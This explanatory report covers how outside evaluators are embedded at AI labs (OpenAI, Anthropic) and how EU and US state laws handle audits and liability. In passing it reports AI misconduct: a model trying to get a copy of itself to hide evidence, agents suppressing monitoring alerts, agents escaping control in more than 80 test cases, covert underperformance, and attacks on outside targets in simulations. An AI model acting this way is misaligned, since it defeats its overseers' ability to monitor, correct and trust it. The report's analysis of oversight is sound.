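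### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that independent evaluators would work inside the company with employee-level access. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access", a phrase OpenAI's critics have quoted ever since.

Neither phrase settles what an evaluator may see, whom it may question or what it may publish. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that tried to fill in the details, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the pledges and set out five minimum conditions:

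- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence after a limited redaction process.
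- Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their money.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The company may withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition makes "employee-level" much more precise. Ordinary employees of a large company cannot open every file, so a company could truthfully describe quite narrow access as employee-like. The signatories chose a senior risk assessor as the standard because an evaluator needs roughly the same access. If an OpenAI employee checking a model for deception can look up the rewards it received during training, an outside evaluator doing the same check should be able to as well.

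Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed the letter, as did the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations had an interest in better terms. The signatories cited AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, as an example of terms companies could adopt. METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio's principles and a mental-health evaluation by Transluce had already drawn on it.

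Later in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and its wording commits the companies to much less than Altman had promised. A company could plausibly claim to have complied after hiring one auditor to read its safety documents.

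### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four will focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. OpenAI says their work complements its own safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Apollo's assessment has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, which comes to about 500 working days in total. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims about subversion (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions) that Apollo will assess:

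- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because if a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, a lack of visible attempts is much weaker evidence that it made none. OpenAI has also given more reason to doubt the fourth claim than any of the others, since it wrote in Astra's system card that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance.

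For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results and records of how staff intervened in training. Apollo can also examine the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, talk to researchers who can explain the context, and run its own tests using OpenAI's computing power. Apollo will publish one report on incentives in training and another on the remaining claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

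UA.News reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. The choice of period could determine the finding on the third claim. OpenAI has already reported that Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, but an assessment that covered only later models could find no attempts without contradicting that report.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will use samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they were still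 discussing its scope. The second assessment would be a good opportunity to check the fixes OpenAI made after the summer pilot.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The second study could be more revealing, because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results. Transluce would need records of what staff recommended and what managers decided, which companies tend to be reluctant to share.

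Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help OpenAI debug them and improve their alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing such an offer is a sign of independence, but a company that helps to build a model is poorly placed to judge it. The signatories of the September letter would probably count this work as business that an independent evaluator should not have.

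### The terms compared

The table compares the September letter with the summer pilot and with Apollo's agreement. AEF-1 appears under duration, where it gives a figure.

| Term | September letter and AEF-1 | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same relevant systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff doing comparable work | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices and with escorts | Relevant code, training data, results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods |
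| Choice of staff to interview | Direct, private conversations with relevant staff | Some technical staff | OpenAI selects them, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
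| Statements that need the company's attestation | None; evaluators keep full editorial control | None reported | Anything learned from employees that Apollo cannot establish independently |
| Right to disclose redactions | Openness about access and terms | No | Yes, with an explanation of how they affect the conclusions |
| Duration | AEF-1 puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more | Three weeks, with 16 weekdays | Four months |

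Apollo's redaction terms are clearly better than those of the pilot and those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which required a tester to get written approval before publishing anything. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and tell readers when missing evidence weakens them. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence, and "confidential information" covers nearly everything an embedded team sees.

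Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it slowed down training. If the logs show this, Apollo can establish it independently and publish it, subject to redaction. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, the attestation rule requires OpenAI to confirm the statement formally before Apollo can use it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

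There is a fair argument for such a rule, since employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a published remark might identify the person who made it. But evaluators could deal with this as journalists do, by looking for a second source and leaving out identifying details. Under the agreement, OpenAI decides whether an employee's account of OpenAI's own mistake can appear. That power is limited because readers can learn something from a refusal. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements about its monitoring, readers will guess at the reason, though they may suspect something worse or milder than what happened.

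The other agreements differ from Apollo's. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because a team studying a training run needs different data from one studying release decisions. But rules about redaction, interviews and the right to disclose them depend little on what a team is studying, so OpenAI could offer every assessor the same ones.

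### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers argue that the November terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

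Slack matters because people often mention a problem there before anyone writes a report about it, and sometimes nobody ever writes one. Evaluators who read only formal documents mostly learn what the company has already decided to record. OpenAI has some reason to hesitate, because Slack also contains personal and commercial conversations unrelated to safety. It could still open selected channels, such as those used by the teams that run training and respond to alerts.

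Apollo's evaluators also can't talk to OpenAI employees as freely as a colleague could. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter the people evaluators most need to hear from, since an employee worried about a model is unlikely to tell an evaluator who must then notify the employer.

In October, METR proposed that researchers studying an unreleased model should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as employees, including access to the training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than this proposal.

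OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, between Altman's promise and the November announcement, added to the doubts. The three later said they feared that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio does not report why OpenAI fired them or establish that the dismissals had anything to do with embedded evaluation. Korbak knew from experience what outside investigators need, but he is not a neutral witness because OpenAI had just fired him.

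OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not yet approved, and have a process for getting statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

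Apollo seems to accept this. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure, and stressed that OpenAI had agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI can still withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Technical difficulty is the hardest reason for outsiders to check, because OpenAI could make almost any request difficult by not assigning an engineer to it.

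Starting small is reasonable when neither side has done this before. A mistake in the first month could expose a valuable training method to competitors, and OpenAI would then probably admit no outside evaluators. But Altman's promise was not limited to a small first phase. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI may well have met the Accord's requirement, which is vaguer and less demanding than what it had already promised.

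The dispute would be easier to settle if OpenAI published a timetable for the next phase. The November restrictions would look like caution if evaluators could choose their own interviewees by the spring, but Korbak's reading would seem more plausible if OpenAI renewed the same terms after four months.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has. Besides announcing the Accenture team, it gave METR's embedded team employee-level access and has no veto over the team's reports. On 20 October METR also published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

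But Anthropic's heavy redactions in November show that the public may see little of what evaluators see. An evaluator with narrower access but fewer redactions could have given readers more to check, though its conclusions might have been less reliable.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the Accord, so they too have pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The September letter also cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as support for embedding evaluators, though such posts commit a company to very little, as Altman's shows.

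Google and Meta had already accepted a lighter kind of company-wide assessment when they took part in the Frontier Risk Report, an exercise METR designed to repeat periodically. One small team can assess several companies this way, and a company that is not ready to house evaluators could agree to it. But METR relied largely on what the companies chose to share, and an embedded team would have a better chance of noticing what they had left out.

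### How access turns into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), written less than two weeks after the pledges, argues mainly that evaluators can work inside a company with access to its systems and still learn little, or learn a lot that they cannot demonstrate to anyone else.

The first difficulty is finding what matters among millions of records. Suppose a training run produced 10 million rollouts and the model sabotaged its task in 100 of them. Evaluators who read 10,000 rollouts at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100, and they would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. They will therefore depend on automated searches, which find only what someone thought to look for, or on AI agents, which made serious mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation.

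Evaluators could measure how well their searches work. Before they begin, an OpenAI team (or preferably another outside group) could plant ten examples of sabotage in a copy of the records. If the evaluators find eight of them and no real cases, they can report that their search catches roughly 80% of sabotage of that kind. Ten examples give only a rough estimate, and a model might misbehave in ways that nobody thought to plant. Still, readers would learn far more from this figure than from a statement that the evaluators had deep access and found nothing.

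The second difficulty is a scarcity of good test methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings testers tried. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that broader evaluations, which cover many interacting agents instead of a single model, bring in more sources of variation. Embedding evaluators helps with the problem Mallen described, because they can study how agents behaved in OpenAI's real work as well as in simulations. But it makes Reuel's problem worse, since a whole company with thousands of agents is much harder to evaluate than one model.

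A four-month assessment could easily end after the model it studied has been replaced. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Findings about training methods and monitoring may still apply to the next model, because companies reuse both, but a finding that one checkpoint behaved well may not. Apollo could reduce this problem by giving OpenAI urgent findings immediately and publishing short interim reports.

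Evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's engineers could use the 61-page report from the summer pilot to repair the monitoring system. The public could learn from a broad summary only that the system had weaknesses and that OpenAI said it had fixed them. A board member or government official might need less detail than the engineers, but enough to judge whether the fixes were adequate. The signatories of the September letter asked to communicate directly with boards partly to meet this need, since a board can read trade secrets without publishing them.

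## Government testing, legal duties and liability

OpenAI can end its outside assessments by letting the contracts run out, and the White House Accord would not prevent this because it is voluntary. A law can require companies to continue outside assessments. It can also reduce the disadvantage a company faces from testing, because its competitors have to test too.

### When every rival has to wait

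In the earlier cost comparison, a hypothetical company loses $5 million for each day of delay, so three weeks of outside testing cost it $105 million. Suppose $4 million of that daily loss comes from customers who go to a rival. If a law makes every developer wait three weeks before launch, rivals can't use the wait to win those customers, and each company loses only the remaining $1 million a day, or $21 million in total.

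A duty to publish reduces the other large cost, the risk that an outsider reveals something embarrassing. In the comparison, this cost was $20 million, based on a 20% chance of a disclosure that would cost $100 million. If the company has to publish its own bad results anyway, only the problems its staff missed add to the risk. If the chance that an outsider reveals one of these is 5%, the expected cost is $5 million. Including the $1 million fee, the total falls from $126 million to $27 million.

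These savings depend on the law covering every serious competitor. A foreign developer that ignores the law, or a developer too small to be covered, could still launch first and take the customers.

A legal duty also removes one reason for testing, since a test that every company must take does not make one look better than its rivals. The company then complies mainly to avoid the penalty. A $1 million fine alone would not deter a company that could save $27 million by skipping a test, though bad publicity and lawsuits might.

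Mandatory disclosure changes what readers can infer when a company publishes no result. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad results because readers cannot tell whether a result exists. If the law requires a biology test and a company publishes no score, readers who know about the requirement can assume the score was bad. This works less well if the law lets each company choose its tests, because a missing result might again mean that the company didn't run the test.

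### The two government institutes

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and the US institute, CAISI, so neither has the conflict of interest that comes from needing developers' fees or donations. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce.

Both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, though. The US institute signed its first agreements, which were voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A government institute that publishes a harsh report therefore risks losing access, as METR does, although a company may hesitate to offend a government that could regulate it or become a large customer.

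Each institute decides what to publish under its own name, but the detailed terms for testing unreleased models are mostly private. Readers usually cannot tell what a developer asked an institute to leave out. Neither institute approves models for release, and UK AISI has said it will not declare any system safe.

Government evaluators can find problems that a company's own tests miss. GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's own test but attacked outside targets in UK AISI's simulations. In 2025, UK AISI had also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had access to unreleased safeguards and could switch some protections off. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them.

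Governments have interests of their own. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the models, because anyone can download them. The finding may well be right, but CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American products. A government can also depend on the companies it oversees. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped the state turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

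### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but a developer may do this itself. The rule on outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

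A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model as well as testing the model itself. The company chooses them. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's process.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as an early public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

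The first exception gives the company more discretion than the second, because the company's own tests help show that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The second is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators.

The company sends a full report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, along with any reports from outside evaluators. It has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The summary may leave out commercially sensitive details.

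Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

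This power goes further than any voluntary arrangement because the developer cannot choose or refuse the tester. But the Commission has no duty to test each new model, so most European evidence will still come from developers and the evaluators they select.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

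The law does not require outside evaluation, but developers must describe their approach to using third parties. A developer could apparently comply by saying that it seldom uses them. This disclosure at least lets readers see which companies tested alone.

SB 53 treats redactions more strictly than some evaluation contracts do. A developer may remove material from its required publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. This rule would not have helped METR and Redwood in the summer pilot, because it applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53.

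According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amended version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before the bill became law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing the model. The company denied the claim (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). Such a group has to rely mainly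 on what the company has published, whereas an auditor could check internal records.

Two further California laws, both from September 2026, regulate auditors instead of requiring developers to hire them. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that the state recognises. These auditors may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the results. They must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but the law does not require anyone to publish their findings about a particular model. The announcement by the bill's author, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary.

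The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Most of METR's and SecureBio's tests probably don't count as such audits, because they examine models and not legal compliance. Auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). In their reports, they must list anything they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. This information would be useful to the public, but the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

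New York's disclosure rules closely follow California's SB 53. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and requires the same summary of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

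As first introduced, the RAISE Act would have required outside auditors too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that this requirement was dropped and predicts that safety advocates will keep pressing for it. A later New York State Senate bill proposes rules for third-party verifiers and would have a state office update those rules as the market and the science change.

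### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The engrossed version predates the signed act, so some of these details may have changed.

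The auditor's report covers whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material departures and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact on the same grounds as in California and must describe what it removed. The attorney general can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions to that copy.

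An audit like this checks the company's conduct against its own framework. If the framework promises outside biology tests before every launch and the company skipped them twice, the auditor should find and report this. But a company that promises only to "consider" outside tests could skip them every time and pass. The law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so the developer has a reason to write a vague one.

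The auditor does not have to test a model. It might confirm that the company ran a promised hacking evaluation without learning whether the harness was too weak to show what the model could do. Leaving out testing makes the audit cheaper and means it need not delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, complying would cost less than the maximum penalty, which is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

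Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes stronger whistleblower protections. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and summarise the disclosures for officers and directors every quarter. An employee who knows that a test result is missing could therefore alert people with the power to demand it.

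| Rule | Who tests or audits | Who chooses them | What must be published | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The developer | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Since August 2025, for companies that sign |
| EU AI Act, Commission's powers | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | No automatic publication of results | Since August 2026 |
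| California SB 53 | The developer, with outsiders optional | The developer | Framework, summaries of risk assessments and results, and outsiders' involvement | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State-recognised auditors, if a company wants one | The company | The state's criteria, but not audit results | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, where an audit takes place | The company | The register of auditors, but not audit reports | From January 2029 |
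| New York RAISE Act | The developer, with outsiders optional | The developer | Much the same as SB 53 | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer tests, and an independent auditor checks compliance every year | The developer | Much the same as SB 53, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Audits from January 2028 |

### Testing without an invitation

These audit rules do little to protect a researcher who has no agreement with a developer and finds a dangerous flaw in its public model. Such research requires trying to get around safeguards, which the company's terms of use may forbid, so the company could close the researcher's account. The researcher also faces some risk of a lawsuit under American law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers and copyright law bans bypassing some technical protections.

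Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still sue, however, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes studies of bias or deception. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI researchers from the ban on bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, partly because it thought the main obstacles to their research were companies' terms of service and account suspensions.

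In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published that year, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body would review the cases. The second promise matters because losing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

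Developers worry that people who want to misuse a model would claim to be researchers. Registering researchers in advance and judging their conduct afterwards would both help to tell real researchers from impostors. Someone who tests whether a filter blocks instructions for a weapon and reports the gap without publishing the instructions has behaved differently from someone who sells the method for getting past the filter.

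The EU Code gives a limited version of this protection to independent evaluators who study a signatory's model after its release. The company agrees not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided they meet conditions such as not misusing private data or deliberately disrupting the service. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which allows time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication but may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

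The American whistleblower rules protect a company's own employees, but an embedded evaluator usually works for another organization. An Apollo researcher embedded at OpenAI who saw the company break the law would apparently not count as one of its "covered employees" under the Illinois bill. AB 1405 protects auditors' staff who report misconduct by the audit firm, not by the company being audited.

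Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to state offices in California, New York and Illinois, but few flaws are serious enough to qualify. The definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so it might qualify only under the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. If a researcher found that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice when a request is rephrased a few times, that would probably not qualify.

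The same trick often works on several companies' models. A researcher who finds one today may have to report it to each company separately, and a company that isn't told about it cannot fix it. Longpre and colleagues therefore want a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared way to send reports to every affected developer.

### Penalties for misleading statements

The California, New York and Illinois texts all forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An outside evaluation can help a developer argue that a safety claim was reasonable if independent experts agreed with it. The evaluation can also be evidence against the developer if the experts disagreed and it made the claim anyway.

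The ban's deterrent effect depends on the chance that a false claim is discovered. If the penalty is $1 million and investigators have a 5% chance of discovering the claim, the expected penalty is $50,000. Annual audits that raised the chance to 50% would increase this to $500,000. That is still a small amount for a large developer, so the damage to its reputation and the threat of other lawsuits probably matter more.

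California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is pursuing OpenAI under older laws with potentially larger penalties. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI tested its experimental models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading statements to the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that its models conceal misbehaviour and have attacked third parties.

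OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Eighty violations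 would cost a defendant $200,000, but if the court counted a misleading promise as a separate violation for each of a million customers, the defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the 80 cases, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival might conclude that it is safer to publish less. If only companies that report their failures get sued, liability will discourage the disclosures that the new state laws are meant to produce.

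Keeping quiet offers limited protection, though, because a prosecutor can force a company to hand over internal records, and Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. A concealed failure is also likely to look worse in court than a published one. The claim about misleading statements depends on a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, which the company could close by promising less or by letting outsiders check that it keeps its promises.

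A company might also avoid running tests because the results could be used against it in court. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies some reason to worry about this. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). A company that runs no tests has no test results that could support such an accusation. This is a good argument for legal duties to test, which make it a violation not to test and prevent companies from using ignorance of the risks as a defence.

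Lawmakers can reward testing with protection from lawsuits. As first proposed, SB 813 would have given an AI developer a defence against injury and property claims if a state-approved private body had certified its model. A later version only presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person try to prove otherwise. In the version that became law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

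The weaker rule gives companies less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor. If a certificate would save a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer could pay a lot for one, and a certifier known to be strict would lose business. If a court can examine the quality of the audit, a certificate from a careless auditor is worth much less.

### Insurers

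An insurer can ask for outside evidence without any law requiring it. Suppose half of AI companies have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million claim and the other half have a 5% chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about $3 million, before its own costs and profit. An audit that costs $500,000 and reliably identifies the safer companies lets them pay $1 million instead, so each saves $1.5 million after paying for the audit. The insurer will then charge companies without an audit $5 million, because it assumes they are the risky half.

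Insurance works like mandatory disclosure, except that the developer's reason to disclose is the price of cover rather than a legal penalty. The insurer would probably prefer to choose the auditor itself, which would stop the developer from influencing the result through its choice of auditor.

The example assumes the insurer knows what to ask for. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents that escape from a test. Insurers may decide they cannot price the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company without cover has more to lose from an accident, but no insurer asks it for evidence.

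Insurance can encourage evaluation of common failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. It does little to encourage evaluation of the catastrophic risks that the state laws address, because the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit.

### Objections to mandatory audits

The American laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so they largely avoid the usual complaint that regulation burdens small companies. A $600,000 audit would take about 0.12% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 12% for one that earns $5 million. The exemption leaves a gap, because a small company might build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that further legislation might be needed.

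Auditors who depend on developers' money are a more serious concern. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Gujarat's original pollution audits show that formal safeguards may not be enough when the company picks the auditor. An early version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit. No state assigns auditors at random, although California's register could make this easier if it attracts enough qualified firms.

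Companies fear that auditors will leak their secrets. The Illinois bill lets companies restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises. It also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests. These rules make leaks less likely, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it.

Any test written into a law could soon be out of date. The state laws avoid this by naming no particular tests and relying instead on each developer's framework, which the developer must review every year. SB 813 directs the state to keep revising its criteria for auditors. The drawback of this flexibility is that developers largely set their own standards.

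Annual audits also look slow when developers release new models every few months, although findings about a company's procedures stay useful for longer than a score for one model. The European Commission's power to order its own evaluation is more useful for urgent questions about a particular model, if the Commission can find people with the skills to carry one out.
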